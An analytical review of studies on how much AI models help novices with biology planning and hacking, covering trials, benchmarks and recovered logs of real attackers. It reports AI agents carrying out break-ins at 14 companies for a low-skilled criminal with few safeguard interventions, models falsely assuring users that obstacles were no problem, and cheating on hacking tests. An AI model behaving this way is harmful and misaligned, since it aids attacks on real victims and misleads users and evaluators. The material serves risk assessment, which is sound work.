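AI developers have run their own trials of newer models, mostly with people who already know some biology. Anthropic reported two in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes when it announces the model.) In the first, biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or defence each had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

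| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than a group of six who had only the internet. But every plan had critical failures, and even the best had two, so none was workable. The better plans did leave less for somebody else to correct. Anthropic adds that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect plan and carrying it out, which remains difficult for experts.

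The agents did about as well as the biologists who used the same model. With five agents and 12 biologists, a modest difference could easily go unnoticed, but there is no sign that users limited the model's performance, as they did in the study of computer-based problems. There is also little sign that a doctorate in biology added much to a written plan. Neither the model nor a biologist from another specialism seems to have been able to recognise the remaining errors.

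In the second trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to develop a scenario for a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and owed a great deal to the model. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Specialists in the relevant fields, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have.

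Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a better result for non-specialists, though the task was defensive. Teams of biologists and experts in using AI planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists instead. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

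The exercise is suggestive at most, because it had five teams and no comparison group working without AI. Unlike the novice trials, it separates inexperience in the specialism from inexperience with AI models, because every team had someone who knew how to get good work out of a model. With that help, missing knowledge of the specialism mattered little to the written plan. But all the biologists had doctoral-level training, so the exercise doesn't show whether a complete beginner would have done as well.

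Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also saw why some expertise still helps. The model tended to start with optimistic plans and to assure users that real obstacles were not a problem. It readily revised those plans when users objected, but those who didn't know enough to object carried the errors forward.

These small exercises strongly influence decisions about AI models. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that they are most of the basis for Anthropic's conclusion that the model cannot replace the rare specialists who could develop a new weapon. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, but that model's system card called the judgement much less clear than before and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

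### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about whose performance to measure. The main argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if they thought they could carry it out. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology doctorates would then have 300 potential attackers in the general population and, on average, 0.2 among the biologists. The biologists would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed to present the same risk.

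Novices may well be the wrong group to focus on. If an untrained person has almost no chance of completing the work, multiplying that chance by 1.4 or even by 10 adds little risk, while a trained person who lacks one specialised piece of knowledge may need only that piece. The histories of Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters do not support a focus on novices either. People with some expertise will probably benefit from a new model before novices do, because they ask better questions and notice more errors. If governments and companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they may recognise the danger late.

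Neither the trial by Hong and colleagues nor the Los Alamos pilot included experienced biologists, so their results can't be used to estimate how much AI would help experts with lab work. Righetti thinks researchers should start testing designs for expert trials now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define. Experts also differ more from one another, which researchers could address by having each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's results.

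The most useful group to add may be people between novices and specialists, who have a degree in biology and some laboratory practice. There are far more of them than specialists, and they could already perform many of the steps that stopped the novices. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, earlier experience of biology did not clearly change how much AI helped with cell culture. But no participant had much laboratory experience, so the trial could not show what effect a year or two of practice would have.

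Anthropic's policy covers people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The company says it is hard to be sure whether its models can significantly help such people produce and use a known biological or chemical weapon, and as a precaution it treats Mythos 5.1 as able to do so. This is consistent with the 2025 trial, which tested older models and had too few completions to rule out a moderate effect.

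### From benchmarks to the bench

Before the trial, the best evidence about AI and biology came from benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3, one of the models participants could use, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about problems in their own specialities. The trial gave reason to doubt the common inference that a novice with such a model would do well in a laboratory.

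Part of the explanation is that experts write the benchmark questions. By the time a question is written, the expert has identified the problem, described it in the right technical terms and included the facts that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed doesn't know which facts matter and may not realise that it has failed. The benchmark therefore tests only the work that comes after the novice's main difficulty, which is recognising and describing the problem.

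Newer benchmarks try to include more of that difficulty. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of working laboratories. The agents received the information that the scientists had at the time and had to choose the next step. Their choices were judged against criteria that biologists had checked. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. An agent could lose points for a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's own, so the score does not directly measure how often the agents were wrong.

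The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. However, Reilly and colleagues showed with one-sentence hints that the agents already had the knowledge they needed. An experienced supervisor could easily give such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. So a model may have the relevant knowledge and still be of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to point out.

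OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes the related criticism that older tests often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's benchmark, from November 2026, has 100 routine tasks based on raw data. Tests like these should predict usefulness at the bench better than exam questions do, but the agents receive the data in digital form. Someone has to produce the data first, and a novice may do that badly.

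### Guidance through smart glasses

If novices learn better from watching than from reading, an AI model that can watch them work might help more than a chatbot. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system from a group at Stanford and Princeton. The wearer's glasses send video to an AI model, which compares it with a written procedure. The glasses display the next step and show a warning if the wearer reaches for the wrong tube.

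According to Le Cong, the Stanford bioengineer who co-leads the group, junior scientists who had trained with LabOS for a week got results in one procedure that he could not distinguish from an expert's. The result is promising but is weak evidence about novices, because junior scientists already have some training, the test covered a single procedure, and Cong, who judged the results, had helped to develop the system. It is also unclear how well the same people would have done after a week with an ordinary teacher. Kourosh Darvish, a robotics researcher at the University of Toronto who did not work on LabOS, said the field needs common standards for testing such systems.

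Video worked less well for the Los Alamos researchers. While preparing their pilot, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but volunteers found it distracting and went back to written instructions. It also often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Models have improved greatly since then, and a system designed for laboratory work should make fewer such mistakes. A system in glasses could correct visible errors, such as a missed step or a badly held instrument, but not errors that the wearer can only feel.

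LabOS is closer to a packaged expert workflow than anything the novices used in the other studies, because it guides a person through a procedure that someone has already chosen and written down. Participants in the laboratory trials used general chatbots and had to find a procedure themselves. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate the effect of more elaborate tools built on top of the models. Neither laboratory trial with complete beginners tested an expert-built harness, which might reduce the errors that come from bad advice and badly framed questions but would probably do less to reduce manual errors.

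The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models during it. Righetti would like a new trial every six months. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

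## Trials with novices in hacking

Hacking needs no manual skill, so a chatbot's written advice could in principle help novices more with hacking than with laboratory work. RAND's trial found little sign of this. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with cybersecurity backgrounds. Half could use leading 2025 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

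Participants attacked practice systems in "capture the flag" challenges, in which finding a hidden piece of text, the flag, proves that the attack worked. RAND arranged the challenges in three chains, each representing a complete attack, and gave participants eight hours.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains show little about uplift except that chatbots did not enable most participants to complete a hard attack.

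An 18-point gain would be large, but the trial was too small to show whether it was real. If 30% of 40 novices had finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% of another 40 had finished it with AI, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence that novices benefit more as limited.

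Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished may understate the benefit, because if AI enabled some slow participants to finish, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at least once, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. Hong and colleagues had removed such restrictions for their biology trial. The RAND trial is therefore better evidence of what novices could get from commercial chatbots in 2025 than of how much those models could have taught them without refusals.

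### Getting started and carrying on

AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which the novice picks up some basic skills, or enough motivation to continue, and goes on to attempt the rest. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance at every stage.

Many more novices will finish a chain of questions if AI helps with every question than if it helps with only one. Suppose a chain has four questions, and a novice has a 50% chance of answering each one they reach. About 6% of novices will complete the chain. If AI raises the chance to 80% on the first question only, 10% will complete it, compared with 41% if AI does so on all four.

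Help with getting started can still increase the number of attackers, because people who would have given up in the first hour keep trying. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers, and AI developers to avoid enabling newcomers.

The trial may have missed some execution uplift, however. Fewer people reached the later questions, so there was less data on those questions. The AI users who reached them probably included some weaker participants whom the chatbot had helped through the early stages, which would have made the AI group look worse on the later questions.

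A case study by Schachner and Wachter (2026), *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, looks more closely at how a novice gets started. Schachner was a computer science student with about six years of IT work experience but no hacking experience beyond one university course in security. Using an AI agent framework designed for security testing, she attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition and solved four. Before the study, she had not known where to start. She said the framework gave her an overview of possible approaches and broke the problems into small steps. The researchers concluded that it had served more as a guide than as a substitute for her own work.

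She also made many more attempts than most of the 29 people who had tried the same challenges and answered a survey. One challenge took her 19 attempts and seven hours, while the survey respondents averaged about four attempts and less than two hours. It took her so long partly because the framework could not use one of its tools correctly, so she had to do a calculation by hand. Someone without her technical background might have stopped there. She gave up on the fifth challenge after 20 attempts and ten hours.

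The study can't establish a success rate because it had only one subject, who was also an author. The framework's maker also supported the work with early access and documentation. The study is more useful as a description of what a user still had to do with an agent from that period. The models were mostly Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than 2026 models.

### Help with understanding programs

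Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied one skill, reverse engineering, which both attackers and defenders use. It means working out what a program does from the compiled version that a computer runs, without the source code. The study had 24 self-described novices and 24 experts. Each person examined two programs of similar difficulty, with AI help on one of them, chosen at random.

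Researchers scored each person's written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent. With AI, novices improved from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a gain of 98% before rounding. Experts barely improved with AI, and the novices' rate with AI was not statistically distinguishable from the experts'.

This is weaker evidence than it appears that AI can replace experience. The novices had two years' experience on average, so unlike RAND's novices, they were not beginners. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the improvement to 0.07 only about a sixth.

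The measure also rewards speed as much as depth. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes scores 0.10 a minute, while someone who fully understands the program and earns all 8 points in 100 minutes scores 0.08. A quick but partial understanding may be of no use to an attacker who needs to find a weakness. Without AI, the novices averaged 3.12 points out of 8 and the experts 4.79, so even the experts often understood only part of a program.

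Novices' results varied widely around the average. Basque and colleagues compared the ten people who did best with AI and the ten who did worst. Novices made up five of the best ten and nine of the worst ten. The best group averaged 0.17 points a minute and the worst 0.02, although the worst group had consulted the AI slightly more often. Previous experience of using AI for this work made no detectable difference.

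Some participants lost time because of the AI's mistakes. Three described a nonexistent security flaw that the AI had suggested, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the relevant part of the program. Participants who asked the AI to find flaws also tended to understand less, though those who were already lost may have been more likely to ask. The study used models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones probably invent fewer flaws.

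### When the model writes the code

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested a form of help between advice and execution, in which the model writes the code and the novice has to use it. In their human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, using either code from mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Che and colleagues had divided each task into steps, and experts had checked that the steps were feasible.

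Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and the tasks were independent, they would do better in at least seven tasks about 3.5% of the time.

A second analysis, which treated each of the eight tasks as a small study and combined the results, found weaker evidence of a benefit. It estimated that a randomly chosen participant with the code had a 59% chance of outperforming one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval was 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. Together, the analyses are fairly good evidence of a modest gain, but a participant who gets one step further has not necessarily completed an attack.

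Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who did tasks both with and without assistance, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean. If the ranking came from people's unaided results, the bottom group would include some who had a bad day and would have improved on their next task anyway.

### The same challenges with an agent

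In RAND's June 2026 retest, Sperisen and colleagues replaced the human participants with Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

| | Original trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chatbots from 2025 | Agent with 2026 models |
| Who carried out the attack | Trial participants | The agent |
| Who gave the instructions | Trial participants | RAND's researchers |
| Easiest chain | Some participants finished | Solved |
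| Harder chains | Nearly all participants failed | Solved |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |

Using the models cost less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and otherwise intervened only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

An agent might do so much better than a person with a chatbot because the person has to describe the situation, try the chatbot's suggestion, and report what happened. A novice may leave out the one line of an error message that matters because it looks unimportant. If an attack takes 30 such exchanges and the novice handles each correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting through all 30 without a mistake is only 21%. An agent can try something else within seconds, and it reads the full output itself, so the user doesn't need to understand the output or describe it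 well.

Newer models must also have contributed. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete alone, measured by the time human experts need, had been doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. AISI acknowledges that this is an inexact guide, because models still struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the change from advice to action also mattered. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues gave GPT-5 a simple harness, and it solved 19 of 30 web-hacking challenges at least once in three attempts, with no human help. RAND's participants also had access to GPT-5, but only as a chatbot. This suggests that the 2025 models already had some of the ability and that novices could not draw it out through conversation. However, the two sets of challenges may differ greatly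 in difficulty, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 could have solved RAND's harder chains as an agent. RAND could test this directly by giving its chains to an agent that runs on one of the models from the original trial.

The retest's times and costs may be slightly too low. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that another model had already made on a target, so not every solution began from a clean start. They treat this as a warning about real systems that owners have only partly repaired after an attack. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its own tests of hacking ability, so a captured flag does not always prove the skill the test was meant to measure. Still, even if the costs were ten times higher, almost anyone could afford them.

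### Would a novice have managed it?

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no hacking expertise can now solve all of these challenges if they can install Claude Code. They add that some non-technical users may find installation daunting, but that it is getting easier, partly because chatbots can help.

This is an inference, because no novice took part in the retest. The researchers had used these challenges before and knew that each had a solution. They could also tell whether a process had stopped or was just slow. A novice might interrupt an agent that was about to succeed, send it in the wrong direction, or give up when it reported a problem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models often did better alone than when novices used them.

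Agents may reduce that problem by requiring less of the user, but they can make errors harder to notice. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying experience in data science used the same agent on the same hiring test. Those who delegated more work to it completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted slower progress so they could check the agent's work.

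People attempting a capture-the-flag challenge are unlikely to make this kind of mistake, because they either have the flag or don't. RAND's conclusion about novices is therefore probably right for challenges like its own. A small trial could test this. If 30 novices tried the challenges with Claude Code and all succeeded, researchers could be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten novices would fail.

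Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a hacking contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team.

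This pattern fits the idea that agents help less skilled people most, but the teams chose whether to use AI. People who had already set up an agent for a contest may have been more capable or more committed than the average entrant. Low-ranked teams are also not necessarily novices. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contest, cautions in its report that entry-level users can lack the knowledge to check an agent's output and the skill to direct it.

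RAND's conclusion is harder to extend to real targets, because its practice systems had weaknesses for participants to find and no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, and add that AI may be helping defenders too. A novice may be at a particular disadvantage against defenders, because he may not realise that they have noticed him or know which of the agent's actions attracted their attention. Even the man who used agents to break into 14 companies left "gaping holes" in his work, according to Fadilpašić's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (2026).

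More recent agents can overcome stronger security, at least in simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a practice network with stronger controls than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This weakens the objection that agents succeed only where a test designer has left them a way in.

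But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which a novice using the public versions would normally face. Strong security controls also differ from a team of people who investigate alarms and change their defences during an attack. Anthropic, which has studied AI models with hacking toolkits, called for more research on how such models perform against actively defended networks.

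### Separating the harness from the user

None of these results shows how much an expert-built harness would help a novice. To find out, researchers would have to vary the harness while keeping the model and the kind of user the same. No published hacking trial appears to have done this.

Bouchari and colleagues compared three specialist harnesses of increasing complexity, all running GPT-5 with no human user. Each harness solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once, but the more complex ones succeeded more consistently. The simplest succeeded in 45 of 90 runs, the next in 50 and the most complex in 53. The most complex harness also needed fewer steps and cost about a third less than the simplest. In this experiment, more complex expert design made the agent more reliable but did not increase the number of challenges it could solve.

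Claude Code, which has no specialist design, also solved 19 challenges, but it ran on a different model, Opus 4.5. It had one attempt at each challenge, while the specialist harnesses had three, so success per run is a fairer measure. Claude Code succeeded in 63% of runs, compared with 59% for the best specialist harness. The difference is small and could come from the model, but nothing here suggests that an attacker would need a specialist's harness to match these results.

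Greater reliability might still help a novice more than an expert, who can see why a run failed and correct the instructions. But, as with expert systems, reliability matters less to someone who can easily retry. Which effect is larger depends on how real novices behave, which a test without users can't measure. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which also distinguishes the model from the harness, likewise defines "help" as what the AI does on its own, not as an improvement in human performance.

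Basque and colleagues came closer to giving novices packaged expertise. They surveyed 153 practitioners of reverse engineering about how they used AI, and built the common uses into the software as six functions with prewritten prompts. Participants used these functions about 1,440 times and the open chat only 75 times. But everyone who had AI had the whole package, so the study can't show how much of the novices' gain came from the prewritten prompts and how much from the models.

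A suitable design already exists for another kind of work. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models to use while trying to speed up a program used in training AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Researchers could adapt this design by giving everyone the same model and randomly assigning the harness: a plain chat window, a general agent, or an agent with an expert's method built in.

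Such a trial might have to be large. In the tests by Bouchari and colleagues, the success rate was 50% with the simplest harness and 59% with the best. If novices had the same success rates, researchers would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one attempt per person. RAND's trial had 157 people altogether. Researchers would need fewer people if each attempted several challenges, and probably far fewer if the trial compared a chatbot with an agent, because that difference is likely to be much larger.

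## What recovered logs and banned accounts show about attackers' skill

RAND's retest involved no novices and no real victims. Some real attacks involve both, and they can leave detailed records because an AI agent logs its user's requests and its own actions. AI companies also keep records of the accounts they ban. Investigators can use these records to separate what an attacker contributed from what the AI supplied, but they can't rerun the attack without the AI.

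### The man who broke into 14 companies

The fullest record of a low-skilled attacker comes from *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware research group OALABS. The attacker had installed his AI agents on someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's working files and gave them to OALABS. The files contained more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

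Claude did most of the technical work. The man often gave it only a vague instruction, and Claude looked for exposed services and weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it had got in, and collected data. After each success, it wrote a report estimating what the data might be worth. The models' safeguards intervened only ten times in all those sessions.

It is harder to establish what he could have done unaided. His copy of Claude Code was stolen from a web developer whose machine was compromised in early February 2026. According to Help Net Security, his files also held other stolen copies, so he seems to have taken over other people's agents routinely. He therefore knew how to run remote servers and recognised that a stolen agent was worth having, which a complete beginner might not. But the logs show that Claude also played a part in breaking into the developer's machine, so the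 theft isn't clear evidence of his own skill.

He had more trouble after the break-ins. He asked the agents how to profit from the data and eventually got a list of options, such as extortion and selling access to other criminals, but nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. He may have made a sale that the logs don't record. He may instead have gotten stuck, because extortion and sales depend on dealing with other people, which an agent can't do as easily as it can write code.

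He also revealed his identity by asking Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name, education and employment links, and by later confirming his home internet address to it. Any experienced criminal could have told him to keep personal information off the machine. He apparently didn't know to ask for such advice, and an agent that treats its user as a legitimate security tester has no reason to offer it.

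As in RAND's retest, vague instructions were enough, this time against real companies. The attacker used models at least a generation behind the best of the time, so an agent running on a better model could probably have done more for him. However, neither account reports how many companies he attacked without success. His 14 break-ins would be alarming if he had attacked 20 companies, but if he had attacked 2,000, they would mainly show that some companies have very poor security.

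### Six hundred firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about six weeks. A firewall controls the traffic that enters and leaves a network. The owners had left the firewalls' login pages open to the internet with only weak passwords, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in the software.

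AWS rates the attackers' own ability as low to medium. They could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks. They used AI services to write their attack plans, with time estimates and expected success rates. The AI services also wrote so many programs that AWS would normally have suspected a well-funded team. Inside several organisations, the attackers copied the entire password database and targeted the backup systems, which is often a preparation for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

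The attackers largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attackers struggled when a network differed from the plan, and they couldn't work out why an attempt had failed. Their programs also broke down in unusual conditions. Their notes record repeated failures against up-to-date systems and describe one victim's most important machines as well protected. When they met good defences, they moved on to an easier target.

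This is close to what the Dreyfus brothers would predict for a novice with a written package. But someone who doesn't care who the victims are can make up for a low success rate by trying more targets. If one attempt in 500 works, 600 successes take 300,000 attempts, which is far too many to make by hand but easy for a program. The same attacker would have very little chance against a particular hospital with competent security staff. The campaign is therefore good evidence that low-skilled people can commit a lot of ordinary crime with AI, but weak evidence that they can successfully attack a chosen, well-defended target.

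It is also unclear how much of the campaign depended on AI, since criminals automated password guessing long before chatbots existed. AI advice probably mattered more once the attackers were inside a network, but AWS judged their progress there to be shallow. The campaign probably had fewer than 600 victims, because AWS found clusters among the 600 firewalls that seemed to belong to a single organisation or service provider.

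### Attackers' own files

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of a larger collection of logs in August 2026. Attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos concluded that people's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Beginners could build malicious software that worked to some degree but couldn't do much to improve it, while experts built highly effective systems. The table summarises five of the cases.

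| Person | What the person brought | What the AI did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions | Clear aims, little understanding of programming | Wrote software for flooding websites with traffic | He depended on the model for repairs, and it increasingly objected |
| Sender of bulk email | Good knowledge of email systems, limited programming skill | Built and ran a mailing platform | A basic email authentication check failed throughout the recorded period |
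| French-speaking data thief | Moderate skill at running attacks, less at programming | Turned public research into an automated tool | The tool collected data from 54 of 9,180 listed targets, and some features did not work |
| Brazilian security tester, possibly working with permission | Junior to intermediate testing skill, less at programming | Ran more than 500 commands and wrote attack code | About 1.9 million password guesses produced no login |
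| Chinese-speaking intruder | Usually a goal, login details or a hint | Took more than 4,200 actions and found a way to view private camera recordings | An attempt to take control of a server failed |

The email sender's experience suggests why skill still matters. He knew enough about email to see that a report that all 2,050 messages had been delivered was implausible, so he told the AI to investigate. A person with no knowledge of email might have believed the report. He couldn't fix the fault himself, though, and the AI spent much of its time repairing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

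The clearest comparison in Talos's study involves bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A capable researcher wrote the agent detailed instructions covering which systems it could test, what each type of flaw was worth, the order of work and how to preserve evidence. The agent produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report. A less experienced person asked for serious flaws of every kind at once and, when the results were poor, urged the agent to try harder without suggesting where. Talos expects reports from such people to have little value, partly because the sender can't answer questions about them.

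The researcher had effectively packaged his own method. Nobody gave the beginner the same instructions, which would have shown how much of the difference the package could remove. The most advanced system Talos describes was also built by people who packaged a method for their own use. It combined more than a dozen specialised agents with 15 written playbooks, could complete a break-in unattended, and succeeded against several organisations, mainly in South-East Asia.

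Talos's conclusion is plausible, but the study has no common scale for skill. Its analysts judged skill largely from the same logs and programs that showed how well each operation went, so some of the link between skill and success could come from this method. For example, a clumsy program could lead them to conclude that its user was unskilled, even though the AI wrote it. The Chinese-speaking intruder also fits the conclusion less well than the others, because he gave the agent little direction and still obtained the recordings.

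AI's role is easy to overstate in another case. A Turkish-speaking operator mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and payment records confirm that the scheme earned some money. He used AI constantly to run his servers. But the conversations Talos recovered don't show that AI helped create or install the mining tools, so he may have set up the profitable part of the business without it.

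### The banned accounts

Anthropic's data seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to classify. They matched 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave each account a three-part risk score out of 100.

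| Part of the score | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clarity of harmful intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the attacker, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and the riskiness of the product used, with coding agents and direct programming access rated highest |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

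Claude graded each account's technical sophistication from its prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues removed that grade from the total score, so that they wouldn't be comparing it with itself, and found that it correlated only weakly with the rest (r = 0.28). This means that differences in sophistication account for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The number of techniques an account used was about as weak a predictor (r = 0.27).

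The kind of help people asked for was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, which counts such activity as especially risky.

Guru and colleagues conclude that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much AI uplifts a person. Their correlation can't establish this, because the score measures what a person can do with AI without subtracting what they could have done alone. Suppose an expert could do 60 units of harm alone and 70 with AI, while a beginner goes from 5 to 65. Their final scores would be close, but the expert would have gained 10 units and the beginner 60. If the beginner instead went from 5 to 15, their final scores would be far apart, but both would have gained 10 units.

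The score is also a poor measure of how far an attacker got, because someone who fails completely can still score quite highly. An account can get points for obvious bad intentions and for using a coding agent before it has harmed anyone, and the impact part of the score counts potential consequences as well as real ones.

The sophistication grades are also prone to error, because Claude assessed people from sessions in which Claude did much of the work. A short instruction to continue could come from a beginner or from an expert in a hurry. Errors of this sort usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. If random error made up half of the variation in both measures, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28.

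The share of accounts in the study with at least a medium risk score also rose, from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude inside networks they had already entered. The trend would be more convincing if an outside group had graded the accounts.

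### How both findings could be true

Talos looked at how good the results were, while Anthropic's score mostly reflects how dangerous the activity was. The man with the televisions would probably score a fair number of points because he had clear aims and used AI to build an attack tool, but he could barely keep the tool working. A skilled attacker who asked for help with one small program might score lower but do more damage.

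Sampling only banned accounts may also have weakened the correlation in Anthropic's data. Suppose that 80 of 100 skilled users and 40 of 100 unskilled ones do something seriously dangerous with a model, and that the company bans all of them but only one in ten of the other users. Among the banned accounts, 80 of 82 skilled users (98%) and 40 of 46 unskilled ones (87%) would then be dangerous. The gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 11 because most of the harmless beginners would be missing from the sample.

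Skill may also matter more at some stages of an attack than at others. The man in the OALABS case and the firewall attackers got into poorly defended systems without much skill. Their lack of skill showed when they had to adapt to good defences, hide their identities or make money. If so, a study that counts only break-ins would find that skill matters little, even though it matters a lot over the whole crime.

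Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further than the account study and argues that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. Its cases support this only in part. Some involved Russian espionage or established criminals, and another involved a group whose members included a computing student who had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. These people weren't beginners, though AI may have greatly increased the speed and scale of their work.

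The report's best example is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and related organisations. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search service for stolen personal data. Claude helped to develop the attack code, including code for a previously undocumented weakness. Anthropic does not establish how skilled the activist already was, and a beginner probably wouldn't have thought of such an elaborate project. Anthropic also found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the money in the operations it studied. It warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

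### Who leaves logs behind

All the logs were recovered because someone made a mistake. The firewall attackers left their plans and their victims' data unencrypted on a public server. Investigators also learned about the Aurora ransomware gang from exposed infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the gang used an AI coding agent against ten victims and that the agent did not always succeed. OODA Loop compared the operator to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call.

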